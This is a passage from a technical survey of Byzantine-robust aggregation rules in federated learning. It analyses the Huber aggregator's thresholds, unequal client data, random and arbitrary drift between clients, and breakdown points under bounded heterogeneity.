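Near one half, the table ranks the Huber aggregator above the trimmed mean because the published bound for the trimmed mean contains 1/(1 − 2ε). Zhao and colleagues explain this by saying that the trimmed mean wastes data by removing most of the reports. But with 500 clients and 249 attackers, a server that trims exactly the attacked fraction drops the 249 largest and 249 smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining two. The result is the coordinate-wise median, which the table marks as good near one half.

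Whenever β is at least ε, the values that survive trimming stay within the honest range, so the trimmed mean's error in each coordinate is at most s, the largest honest deviation, for every ε below one half. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in its bound comes from a proof step that allows the errors of the dropped and false values to add up. The Huber aggregator's actual error, however, can grow without limit. In the arrangement used for the example with 248 attackers, having 249 attackers out of 500 gives an error of about 7.9, and the error can be larger still in larger federations.

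The median would also fail this test if its table entry were based on its published bound, because the constant in Yin and colleagues' theorem reaches about 38 when the total share of shifted ranks is 0.49. The median's "Yes" is still correct, and the trimmed mean's "No" is wrong for the same reason.

The "Yes" for the geometric median of means needs a qualification, because Minsker's factor depends on the share of spoiled batches rather than attacked clients. Zhao and colleagues use 2q + 1 batches in their experiments, so q attackers can spoil almost half of the batches however small ε is. With q = 100, the factor is 7.1 whether there are 500 clients or 5,000.

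For high-dimensional rules, the "No" near one half fairly described the filtering methods available at the time. The errors of two such methods grow like 1/(1 − 2ε) and (1 − 2ε)^(−3/2), according to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*. That late-2024 paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose error has the optimal form √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) under bounded covariance, with no factor of d. The algorithm needs ε as an input, and its running time is far from linear.

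The coordinate-wise rules, the geometric median of means and the Huber aggregator do better in the running-time column. The "No" for high-dimensional rules in that column applies to simple implementations of filtering, not to the faster ones mentioned earlier.

Only the high-dimensional rules are optimal in d, but the Huber aggregator's proven bound grows more slowly with d than the trimmed mean's. Zhao and colleagues bound the length of the whole error vector, so the grid over W and the set of directions enter the same logarithm and together contribute one factor of √d. The coordinate-wise proof of Yin and colleagues has that factor twice, which makes the trimmed-mean bound about seven times as large for d = 50, ignoring differences in constants.

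That ratio compares two upper bounds, as do several entries in the table. An upper bound only limits how large a rule's error can be, so showing that one rule is worse than another requires data and an attack for which its error is actually larger. Some of the table's verdicts have this support, but the trimmed mean's "No" near one half does not. Exponentially distributed gradients give the median a bias of order 1/n, and attackers who all pull in one direction raise the Huber aggregator's error by the factor of √d. Zhu and colleagues also cite proofs that, under bounded covariance, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error of at least order √(εd/n).

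Published bounds can also be loose for a long time without anybody noticing. *Fixing by Mixing* described its bounds for several rules as tight, and Bareilles and colleagues later improved the one for Krum. Even so, with 500 clients and 100 attackers, their results only place Krum's worst-case squared error between 1.6 and 7.8 times the variance of the honest updates. They leave open the exact values for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median.

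## Choosing the threshold without knowing the attacked fraction

Zhao and colleagues claim that their aggregator needs no knowledge of ε, but their theorem restricts T to a range that depends on σ, the noise level of a single gradient. When clients hold equal amounts of data, T must be of order σ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, so the server has to know how noisy honest updates are.

As shown earlier, T = 4r₀ is large enough for every attacked fraction ε up to 1/4, where r₀ bounds how far any honest update lies from the true gradient, so the server can use this threshold without knowing ε exactly. The bound on the attackers' contribution is still smaller when fewer clients are attacked, whereas the trimmed mean's guarantee depends on how much the server trims. A server that knew ε could lower T to 2r₀/(1 − 2ε), but this would improve the Huber bound by at most a third.

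Similarly, in an experiment on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues kept T = 0.2 when they raised ε from 0.2 to 0.4, and the aggregator still performed well.

The claim depends on light tails. Suppose the server knows only the variance V of the honest updates, and consider a single parameter. If an honest update lies at distance u > T from the centre, clipping removes u − T, which is at most u²/(4T). Clipping therefore shifts the honest average by at most V/(4T), and the attackers shift it by about εT. The sum of these shifts is smallest at T = ½√(V/ε), so the best threshold depends on ε and grows without limit as ε approaches zero. With sub-exponential tails, hardly any honest updates lie beyond a few times the typical spread, so raising T past that point would gain almost nothing, whatever ε is.

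### What a wrong threshold costs

The exponential gradients used earlier, with mean 1 and n = 20, illustrate both kinds of mistake. Each client's average has a standard deviation of 0.22. The table gives the error of the Huber aggregate for a very large number of clients, first without attackers and then with 10% of clients sending very low values.

| T | T in standard deviations | Error, no attackers | Error, 10% attackers |
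|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.076 |
| 2.24 | 10 | Below 0.0001 | 0.25 |

A threshold that is too small brings back the median's bias, while one that is too large gives the attackers more influence, which eventually grows in proportion to T. In this example, too large a threshold does much more harm. The proven guarantees, however, are weaker for small thresholds. For T below 2r₀, the proof by Zhao and colleagues bounds the error only by about r₀.

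The theorem's constants are of little use for setting T. With the r₀ of 112 found earlier for the regression simulation, T would have to be at least 448, and 100 attackers could move the aggregate by about 112. Zhao and colleagues got their good results with T = 1, well below the range that the main theorem covers, and do not say how they chose it. This threshold is less than the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient, so most honest updates received less than full weight.

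The noise also changes during training. If the regression starts from w = 0 and the loss is half the squared error, a typical honest update initially lies about 11.4 from the true gradient, compared with 1.6 near the optimum. The theorem uses one σ for all parameters in W, so T has to be set for the noisiest point. With T = 11.4, attackers controlling 20% of clients can still move the aggregate by up to about 2.9 at the end of training, compared with about 0.4 if T were 1.6.

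### Clients with unequal amounts of data

An honest client with 2,000 samples sends an update about ten times as accurate as that of a client with 20. If the large client's update lies far from the others, this is strong evidence of an attack, but the small client's may simply be noisy. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each client,

Tᵢ = T₀ + M/√nᵢ,

where M is of order σ√d, up to logarithms. The part M/√nᵢ covers the client's own sampling noise. T₀ is the same for everyone and leaves room for the attackers to move the aggregate a little before any honest client's pull reaches its limit. Without it, clients with a great deal of data would have thresholds close to zero, and even a small shift would take the aggregate out of their range.

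Each client's pull is also weighted by nᵢ, so its maximum is nᵢTᵢ = nᵢT₀ + M√nᵢ. If T₀ is negligible, a client with 100 times as much data as another has a maximum pull only ten times as large.

The definition of ε has to change as well, because a few attackers may hold much of the data. Zhao and colleagues take ε to be the larger of the share of clients that are Byzantine and the share of all samples that those clients hold. Suppose that five of 500 clients hold 1,000 samples each and the other 495 hold about ten each, for a total of about 10,000. If the only attacker is one of the five large clients, ε = 0.1, because that client holds 10% of the data despite being 0.2% of the clients. If the attackers are fifty of the small clients, ε is also 0.1, because they make up 10% of the clients, though they hold about 5% of the data.

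The proof follows the same balance of forces as before. Let R/√nᵢ bound the distance from client i's honest update to the true gradient, and let M be at least 2R. The attackers can change the total pull by at most the sum of nᵢTᵢ + 2R√nᵢ over the Byzantine clients. The T₀ part of this is at most εNT₀. The rest is (M + 2R) times the sum of √nᵢ, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds using both shares:

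Σ √nᵢ ≤ √(number of attackers × their samples) ≤ √(εm · εN) = ε√(mN).

The honest clients hold at least (1 − ε)N samples and resist with that stiffness as long as the aggregate stays within T₀ of the all-honest average. The attackers can therefore shift it by at most

[εT₀ + ε(M + 2R)√(m/N)]/(1 − ε).

This is no more than T₀, as the argument requires, if

T₀ ≥ ε(M + 2R)√(m/N)/(1 − 2ε).

Choosing T₀ of this order gives the rate

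Δ ≤ C · (ε/(1 − 2ε) · √(m/N) + 1/√N) · √(d ln(N/δ)).

Since N/m is the average number of samples per client, √(m/N) replaces 1/√n. For small ε, the rate is the same as with equal data sizes, which Zhao and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The rates match partly because the new definition of ε already gives more weight to attackers with more data.

That definition is also conservative, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step requires only the square root of the product of the two shares. For the single large attacker above, this is √(0.002 × 0.1), or about 0.014. Only the T₀ part of the bound requires the full data share of 0.1.

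The condition on T₀ contains ε, so here the server does need an upper bound on the attacked fraction. Setting that bound too high does fairly little harm. All values in the table are for M = 2R and in units of R√(m/N).

| Assumed upper bound on ε | T₀ | Largest shift, true ε = 0.01 | Largest shift, true ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.12 | 1.33 |

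Planning for 40% attackers instead of 10% makes the guaranteed bound less than three times as large, and the bound still shrinks in proportion to the true ε. If all clients hold the same amount of data, the middle row gives the equal-size threshold, T = 4R/√n, with the same limit of 1/4.

The proof applies the bound R/√nᵢ to every honest client, but the bound holds only for clients with enough data, about 1,120 samples with the constants used for the regression example. The theorem is meant for uneven data, but it therefore requires even the smallest client to have a fairly large data set.

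Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on clients with much less data. They shuffled the training samples and cut the list at random places, which in the regression problem leaves about 25 of the 500 clients with a single sample. They set Tᵢ = 2/√nᵢ, without T₀, and used the attack they had designed against their own aggregator, at ε = 0.2. On the digits, the Huber aggregator did nearly as well as with equal data sizes, while the other aggregators lost some accuracy.

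The factor of 2 was the same for the regression with 50 parameters and the digit classifier with about 25,000, although M should grow with √d if the noise is similar in every direction. The experiment supports the dependence on nᵢ, but it doesn't show how to choose M for a new problem.

### Limited influence and privacy

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Mean Estimation under User-level Differential Privacy* (2024) uses the same estimator for *user-level differential privacy*, which requires that replacing all of one user's data barely changes the probabilities of the published results. A server can achieve this by adding random noise in proportion to the *sensitivity*, the largest change in the result that replacing one user could cause.

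The plain mean of unbounded data has infinite sensitivity. The Huber estimator's sensitivity is at most (T + Z)/(m − 1) if m users have equal amounts of data and every user's average lies within Z of the overall average, with Z slightly smaller than T. With 500 users, T = 1 and Z = 0.5, replacing one user moves the estimate by at most 0.003. If up to k users are outliers, the bound is about 2T/(m − k). The paper combines these bounds into a noise level that is safe for every possible data set, and clips the result to a known range in case there are too many outliers. A smaller T therefore reduces both the noise and the attackers' influence.

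When users have unequal amounts of data, the paper caps each user's weight at a fixed multiple of the average data size and stops lowering Tᵢ once a user reaches the cap, so one very large user cannot dominate the result. The federated rule of Zhao and colleagues has no cap, so a client with a third of the samples always has a third of the total weight.

The paper tunes the thresholds separately for each case in its experiments because the theoretical values come from upper bounds that overstate the error. It treats the thresholds as fixed before anyone sees the data, so tuning them uses none of the privacy budget. A server that computes the threshold T from the clients' updates would have to account for what T reveals about them.

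### Thresholds computed from the updates

Two papers from 2026 set the threshold from the updates themselves, so it can follow the noise as training proceeds. Gaucher and colleagues need only an upper bound q on the number of attackers. Starting from an initial guess y, the server repeats these steps:

1. Compute the distance from y to each of the m updates and sort the distances from largest to smallest.
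2. Set the threshold τ to the 2q-th largest distance.
3. Clip every difference Xᵢ − y to length τ, add up the results, divide by m − q and move y by that amount.

The number 2q ensures that clipping honest updates compensates for the attackers' pull. At most q of the 2q most distant updates are false, so at least q honest updates lie at distance τ or more. After a step, the distance from y to the honest mean is at most

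(1/(m − q)) · [sum of the honest distances in excess of τ + qτ].

Each of those q or more honest updates contributes its distance minus τ, and the attackers contribute at most τ each. The τ terms cancel, which leaves a sum of at most 2q honest distances. The false updates no longer appear in the bound, however extreme they are, and the server does not need to know the variance. The errors shrink from step to step if 2q/(m − q) is below 1, that is, if the assumed number of attackers is less than a third of all clients.

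In the ten-client example, the output depends heavily on q, the number of attackers the server assumes. The earlier output of 1.1 used q = 2, the true number. With q = 3, the output is 1.075, which is even closer to the honest average of 1.0. With q = 1, the threshold is the second-largest distance, which belongs to an attacker, so the server clips nothing and the output is 20.8. In general, the attackers can set the threshold once there are at least 2q of them.

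Wang and colleagues use a formula that contains both ε and the variance V of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from the honest mean x̄. At step k, with the current estimate vₖ, the threshold is

τₖ = √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(‖vₖ − x̄‖² + V).

When vₖ is at the honest mean, this gives 2√V for ε = 0.2 and about 10√V for ε = 0.01. It rises as ε falls, as in the earlier calculation for updates with a known variance and no assumption about their tails.

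The server knows neither x̄ nor V, so Wang and colleagues estimate both. They estimate x̄ with the coordinate-wise median. To estimate V, they compute the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, in each coordinate and sum the squares. In the ten-client example, the median is 1.05 and the MAD is 0.2. This is close to the honest reports' standard deviation of 0.23, whereas the standard deviation of all ten reports is 39.6. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives a threshold of 0.4 at the median, and the Huber aggregate with this threshold is 1.11.

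For normally distributed updates, the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations. Statisticians usually multiply it by 1.48 to correct for this, but Wang and colleagues do not, so their formula underestimates the spread by about a third. Attackers can also influence the estimate. If 40% of clients are attackers, they can roughly double the MAD by sending distant values on both sides, or reduce it to about a third of its original value by all reporting the median. They could change an ordinary standard deviation much more.

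Wang and colleagues also prove that the Huber aggregator remains robust if the server overestimates the number of attackers, as long as the estimate stays below half of all clients. Overestimating makes the error bound larger. They suggest assuming the largest possible number, for example 12 attackers among 25 clients. If 20% of clients are actually attackers, this roughly halves the threshold, so the server clips more of the honest updates.

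Underestimating the attacked fraction is more dangerous, and they warn that it can make the algorithm diverge. This can happen because the threshold in their formula grows with the distance between vₖ and x̄. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers but the server assumes fewer than about 6%. Whenever the attackers push the estimate away from the honest mean, the threshold grows enough to let them push it further at the next step. This cannot happen with a fixed threshold T, because each attacker's pull stays limited to T.

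In their experiments, estimating the spread worked about as well as knowing it, and assuming the largest possible number of attackers reduced accuracy only slightly. However, they ran both tests on their own rule, which ignores updates beyond the threshold. The Huber aggregator still gives each such update an influence of τ, so an overestimated threshold could harm it differently.

All these thresholds are larger when honest clients hold different kinds of data, because each threshold must then cover the differences between clients as well as sampling noise.

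### How many attackers to plan for

Recent papers on defences use very different attacked fractions. *SLVR* (2025) assumes a small fraction, such as 10%, and calls this standard in the literature. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) tests 0, 5, 10 and 20%. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes only that fewer than half of the clients are attackers. These are assumptions and test settings, not measurements of how many clients attackers control in deployed systems. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) examines that question for production systems.

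The plausible attacked fraction ε depends heavily on the size of the federation. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member means ε = 0.1. In an application with ten million phones, an attacker would have to control 100,000 devices to reach even ε = 0.01.

Phone systems also use only a sample of devices in each round, so the fraction of attackers varies between rounds. If 1% of all phones are attackers and each round uses 50 phones, the average round has half an attacker, but about 9% of rounds, or 45 in 500, have two or more. A server that runs the algorithm of Gaucher and colleagues with q = 1 would have no protection in those rounds, so it has to plan for the worst round likely to occur. A fixed threshold that suits the noise doesn't need this adjustment, because two attackers among 50 clients are only 4%.

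## Clients whose data differ at random

The guarantees for the Huber aggregator so far assume that all honest clients sample from the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues also analyse clients whose data differ slightly. In their model, each client i has its own expected gradient μᵢ(w), and its sample gradients vary around it. The m expected gradients are drawn independently from one distribution with mean ∇F(w), the global gradient. The difference μᵢ(w) − ∇F(w) is the client's *drift*.

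In every direction, a sample's gradient is sub-exponential around μᵢ(w) with parameter σ, and the drift is sub-exponential with parameter σ_μ, so both have light tails. If σ_μ = 0, the clients are i.i.d. again.

In linear regression, for example, suppose that client i's data follow the coefficients w∗ + aᵢ, where aᵢ is random with mean zero, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. If the loss is half the squared error, then μᵢ(w) = w − w∗ − aᵢ, so the drift is −aᵢ for every w, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

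### The four terms of the bound

Theorem 3 of Zhao and colleagues allows clients to hold unequal amounts of data. With suitable thresholds, the aggregation error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

Δ ≤ C · [(ε/(1 − 2ε) · √(m/N) + 1/√N + σ_μ√(Σnᵢ²)/N) · √(d ln(N/δ)) + εσ_μ d ln(N/δ)].

The first two terms are the i.i.d. bound for unequal data sizes.

The third term arises because the federation contains only m clients, whose drifts do not average to exactly zero. It matters only if the model is meant for the whole population the clients come from. If the aim is to fit just the m participating clients, their average gradient is the target and the term vanishes.

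√(Σnᵢ²)/N is 1/√m when clients have equal amounts of data and larger when the amounts differ, because the aggregator weights clients by their data. In the earlier example with five clients of 1,000 samples and 495 clients of about ten, the drift averages out only as well as it would among 20 equal clients. A large client estimates its own gradient accurately, but it is still only one draw from the population. With σ = 1 and σ_μ = 0.2, an update's variance in each direction is 0.04 + 1/nᵢ. The best weights for an average without attackers would therefore give a large client about 3.4 times the weight of a small one, whereas weighting by data size gives it about 100 times the weight.

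The fourth term is the extra harm attackers can do by hiding among honest clients whose data differ. In the proof, this term also has a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is missing from the main text.

This term grows with d instead of √d because the drift can have heavier tails than the sampling noise. Averaging over a client's n samples makes the tails of the sampling noise nearly Gaussian, but each client draws its drift only once. For a single sub-exponential draw, the proof's bound on the worst client grows in proportion to K, the logarithm from the proof of Theorem 1, which is of order d. If the drift is Gaussian, the bound grows only with √K, and the fourth term becomes εσ_μ√d.

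### When more data stops helping

Suppose all clients hold n samples and let n grow without limit. The two i.i.d. terms vanish, and what remains, up to logarithms, is

σ_μ√(d/m) + εσ_μd.

The logarithm in the published bound contains N, so the bound increases slowly as n grows. This happens because the proof uses a grid over W whose spacing shrinks as N grows. A coarser grid would avoid it.

This example uses m = 500, d = 50, σ = 1, σ_μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The table omits constants, logarithms and the factor 1/(1 − 2ε).

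| Samples per client | Two i.i.d. terms | Two drift terms, Gaussian drift | Two drift terms, sub-exponential drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 0.072 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

A typical client's drift exceeds its sampling noise once n is above (σ/σ_μ)², which is 25 here, so collecting much more data than that from each client helps little. Recruiting more clients reduces only one of the two drift terms. With 50,000 clients, σ_μ√(d/m) falls from 0.063 to 0.006, but the attackers' term stays the same if they still control a tenth of the clients.

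The dependence on ε remains linear, because each attacker's pull is still limited to T.

No aggregator can remove the floor. With unlimited data, an honest client's update is a single exact draw from the population of clients, so the problem reduces to the i.i.d. case with n = 1 and σ_μ in place of σ, and the earlier lower bound applies. If the drift is Gaussian and ε = 0.1, attackers can hide a shift of 0.056, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.028.

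### The threshold has to cover the drift

The proof of Theorem 3 uses the same force-balance argument as the i.i.d. proofs. Let r_μ bound the drift of every client at every w, and let R/√nᵢ again bound client i's sampling noise. An honest client's update can now be up to r_μ + R/√nᵢ from the global gradient, and the expected gradients of two honest clients can be up to 2r_μ apart.

The threshold keeps its earlier form, Tᵢ = T₀ + M/√nᵢ, but T₀ now has to cover the drift as well. Honest clients resist with their full stiffness only while the aggregate stays within T₀ − 2r_μ of the all-honest average. The attackers cannot push it beyond that distance if

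T₀ ≥ [2r_μ + ε(M + 2R)√(m/N)]/(1 − 2ε).

They can then shift the aggregate by at most

[ε(T₀ + 2r_μ) + ε(M + 2R)√(m/N)]/(1 − ε).

With unlimited data, these become the i.i.d. formulas with r_μ in place of r₀.

This condition on T₀ appears in the appendix, but the main text builds T₀ from two parts. Up to logarithmic factors, the first lies between εσ√(d/n) and σ√(d/n) when clients hold equal amounts of data, and the second is of order σ√(d/N). Neither contains σ_μ, and both shrink to zero as clients collect more data. The aggregator would then become the geometric median, even though the honest updates remain spread out.

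The smaller value cannot be right in general. Suppose there are no attackers, the model has one parameter, and the drift follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero and standard deviation 1. As the number of clients and their data grow together, the aggregate tends to the median of this distribution, which is 0.31 below its mean, but the theorem's bound tends to zero. The bound's fourth term matches the appendix's condition, so the main text probably contains an error. A server should follow the proof.

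It therefore needs a rough estimate of σ_μ as well as σ. A client can estimate σ from its own samples, but σ_μ can be estimated only by comparing clients, some of which may report false values. The rule of Gaucher and colleagues has an advantage here because it sets its threshold from distances that already include the drift.

The proof's formula for r_μ gives a value far too large to use directly. With K = 560, as in the regression simulation, it gives about 2,240σ_μ, or 448 for σ_μ = 0.2. In that regression a client's drift does not depend on w, and the longest of 500 Gaussian drifts in 50 dimensions would be only about 1.8 for the same σ_μ.

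Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of drift with ε = 0.2, drawing each component of aᵢ from N(0, 0.2), and the Huber aggregator still outperformed the other rules. They do not say which threshold they used. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, a typical drift has length 1.4, close to the sampling noise of 1.6 for a client with 20 samples. If it is the variance, the length is 3.2. Either way, most honest updates would lie beyond the threshold with T = 1, the value used in their i.i.d. regression. This does little harm when the drift is symmetric, as it was here, so the experiment is weak evidence about skewed drift or the choice of T₀.

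### What random drift leaves out

The model suits a large federation whose clients differ through many small, independent causes, such as sensors with separate calibration errors. Independence matters as much as the number of clients, because a shift that all the honest clients share does not average out. If 500 drifts are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average is typically about 0.009 in each coordinate, while a shared shift of 0.2 stays at 0.2.

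*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) drops the independence assumption and lets each honest client's distribution differ from the target in any way by up to η. No algorithm can then learn the target with error below order η + ε/√n, even with infinitely many clients. If the differences were random, the η term would shrink as more clients joined. The proof takes two targets and shifts the honest clients' distributions under each towards the other by η, so the attackers have to hide only the remaining difference. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019), which lists federated learning among the applications, cites an algorithm that achieves this order of error with enough clients if ε is below 1/900.

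The drift also has to be unrelated to each client's amount of data. If people who type a lot also write differently, weighting clients by nᵢ moves the average towards them, which the theorem does not account for.

Zhao and colleagues set aside federations whose clients fall into distinct clusters. Their assumption technically allows these, because any bounded drift is sub-exponential. If half the clients drift by D in one direction and half by D in the opposite direction, the assumption holds with σ_μ = D. But the threshold then has to be at least 2D, which lets each attacker pull the aggregate strongly. The global gradient also lies midway between the clusters and may suit neither. Label skew has a similar effect. When each client holds images of only one digit, the honest gradients form ten groups, and the distances between groups can be as large as the gradients' norms.

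A different problem arises when a small group of honest clients differs from the rest, because a T low enough to limit attackers also limits that group. Suppose 98% of honest clients report 0 and 2% report 10, so the true mean is 0.2. With T = 1, the aggregate is about 0.02, so the small group loses nine tenths of its influence. With T = 10, the aggregate is exactly 0.2, but attackers who control 2% of clients could shift it by about as much as the small group does.

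Such groups are an extreme case of heavy tails. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) calculated how heavy tails affect the error for a single parameter, assuming that honest clients share one distribution with a bounded v-th moment. For v above 2, the attackers' contribution to the error is the larger of (ε/n)^(1−1/v) and ε/√n, up to logarithms. The first term comes from the tails and the second from the bulk of the distribution, and they are equal at ε = n^(1−v/2). With v = 4 and n = 100, the attackers' contribution is therefore linear in ε once more than 1% of clients are attackers.

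Large data sets do not reduce the error from heavy-tailed drift in this way. A client with unlimited data corresponds to n = 1, where the tail term ε^(1−1/v) is always larger than the linear term ε. For v = 4 and ε = 0.01, the tail term is 0.032 and the linear term is 0.01, in units of the spread between clients. The linear dependence on ε in Theorem 3 therefore comes mainly from the light tails of the drift. If only the variance of the drift is bounded, the error can grow with √ε, as it does when clients differ arbitrarily.

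### Drift in federated regression

In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derive the spread of honest gradients from the data instead of assuming a bound on it. Each honest client has its own regression coefficients and draws n fresh samples in every round. The result covers every aggregator with a *robustness coefficient* κ, meaning that the squared distance from its output to the mean of the honest updates is at most κ times their variance.

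Let Γ be the average squared distance between two honest clients' true coefficients. For linear regression, the bound on the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, averaged over the rounds, has three terms. The first depends on the starting point and shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second comes from label noise and shrinks as 1/n. The third is of order κΓ, apart from a small correction that also shrinks as 1/n. With unlimited rounds and data, only the term of order κΓ remains.

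Like Theorem 3, this result implies that more data cannot remove the advantage attackers gain from differences between honest clients, but the size of the remaining error differs. Gaussian drift gives Γ ≈ 2dσ_μ², which is 4 in the example with 500 clients. Even if κ is as small as ε = 0.1, the remaining gradient is of order √0.4 ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.14 for the attackers' term in Theorem 3. The regression bound grows with √ε because it uses only the variance of the honest updates, not their tails. It has no term corresponding to σ_μ√(d/m) because the target is the average over the honest clients who take part.

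The paper also explains the constant B, which many earlier analyses took as given when they assumed that the variance of honest gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖². One earlier guarantee requires κB² < 1. In the regression model, G² consists of Γ and label noise, while B² is of order 1/n, so κB² < 1 holds for any fixed κ if each round uses enough fresh data.

This depends on the assumption that every client's inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Suppose instead that all clients have the same single coefficient, but the input variance is 0.5 for half of them and 1.5 for the rest. Their expected gradients are 5 and 15 at a distance of 10 from the optimum, and both are zero at the optimum. B² is then 0.25 for any n. Theorem 3 also handles this example poorly, because σ_μ has to hold for every w in W, including where it must cover a drift of 5 that disappears by the end of training.

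### The factor √d, and models for individual clients

An earlier rough argument suggested that the Huber aggregator cannot avoid its factor of √d. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) prove this for Gaussian data and identical clients in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*. In large federations with many parameters and ε at most 1/4, for every threshold, some attack causes an error of at least order ε√(d/n) with probability at least 3/16. Setting n = 1 and replacing the sampling noise with Gaussian drift gives εσ_μ√d, so the floor for Gaussian drift has the right order for this aggregator.

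Their own method uses filtering, which requires an estimate of how much honest updates normally vary in each direction. Each client computes an estimate from its own samples, and the server averages those that agree with enough of the others. For a model with 25,000 parameters, each estimate has about 312 million distinct entries, so the method is practical only for much smaller models.

Filtering reduces the error term that attackers cause under i.i.d. data to ε/√n, but its bound also contains √ε·h, where h is the root-mean-square distance of the clients' gradients from their average. Tian and colleagues prove that this second term is unavoidable if the clients may differ in any way consistent with h, but their lower bound does not apply to light-tailed random drift. In the example, h is about 1.4 and √ε·h is 0.45, again more than the 0.14 for the Huber rule under Gaussian drift.

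A client may also care more about its own optimum than about the shared one. In the Gaussian mean problem with σ = 1, a typical client's own mean lies σ_μ√d from the shared mean, but the client can estimate its own mean to within about √(d/n) from its n samples. Once n exceeds 1/σ_μ², or 25 in the example, this local estimate is typically closer to the client's mean than even a perfect estimate of the shared mean would be.

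The Huber loss already offers a compromise between one shared model and a separate model for each client. Tian and colleagues note that minimising it is equivalent to giving each client its own estimate and adding a penalty of T times the estimate's distance from a common centre. A client whose data alone would give an estimate within T of the centre receives the centre itself. Any other client receives the estimate from its own data, moved towards the centre by T. If the threshold T is large enough to cover all the drift, every honest client therefore receives the same model.

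Sharing only part of the model can remove the floor. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the clients train a common set of features, while each client fits its own final linear layer and keeps it private. The server aggregates only the gradients for the features. If some common set of features suits every honest client, these gradients agree at the optimum even though the final layers differ. Every term in the error bound then shrinks with more rounds or more data, so differences between clients leave no lasting error. The analysis assumes that every client solves for its final layer exactly in each round.

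The method in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) also learns a shared structure, and its error bounds improve as the honest clients become more alike. The paper reports good results with up to 80% of the data sets contaminated, far beyond the limit of one half for a single shared model. The method guarantees each client at least the accuracy it would reach alone, since an honest client can always fall back on its own data.

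## Clients whose data differ arbitrarily: robustness coefficients and breakdown points

Light-tailed random drift poorly describes a federation in which one hospital treats only children or one laboratory works only on reaction chemistry. A more cautious analysis treats the honest clients' losses F₁, F₂, … as fixed functions that need not come from a common distribution, and assumes only a limit on how much their gradients differ. The aim is to minimise F, the average of these losses.

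### Bounded heterogeneity

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the condition behind the constants G and B of the regression analysis above, known as *(G, B)-bounded heterogeneity*. For every w,

average over honest clients of ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖².

G limits how much honest gradients differ at the optimum, where ∇F is zero. B allows them to differ more as the model moves away from the optimum.

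Most earlier work set B = 0, which rules out even some simple regressions. Suppose two honest clients share one parameter w. The first client's loss is w²/2. The second client's inputs are all zero, so its loss does not depend on w. Their gradients are w and 0, with variance w²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once w is large enough. This variance equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

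For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest clients and F is μ-strongly convex. The matching G² is twice the average squared gradient of the honest clients at the optimum. This B² can be far larger than necessary. In the earlier regression example with input variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the formula gives 2, but the true value is 0.25.

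### A breakdown point below one half

The *breakdown point* is the attacked fraction at which an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large. With identical clients it is at most one half. Allouah and colleagues prove that under (G, B)-bounded heterogeneity it is at most

1/(2 + B²),

and that below this fraction no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient ‖∇F‖² smaller than

(G²/4) · ε/(1 − (2 + B²)ε).

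A limiting case of their construction explains the breakdown point. Suppose two of ten clients are attackers. Two clients have the loss (w − z)²/2, two have the loss w²/2, and the other six have data that contain no information about w, so their gradients are zero. Either of the first two pairs could be the attackers. If the pair with minimum z is honest, the honest average gradient is (w − z)/4 and the variance is 3(w − z)²/16, so B² = 3. B² is also 3 if the other pair is honest. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, and any w it chooses lies at least |z|/2 from one of the two possible optima. Since z can be arbitrarily large, the error is unbounded. This matches the formula, which gives a breakdown point of 1/(2 + 3) = 0.2, the fraction of attackers here.

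Attackers can therefore take over a parameter if there are at least as many of them as honest clients whose data bear on it. If only 1% of phones use a certain emoji, attackers who control another 1% can report a false pattern of use, and the other 98% have no data that would distinguish it from the real one.

Allouah and colleagues compared this limit with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit and the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients. Once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients (four or more attackers), the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all failed to converge, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, described below. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The failures are consistent with the theorem but do not confirm it, since some other rule might have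 converged.

### Two optimal rates

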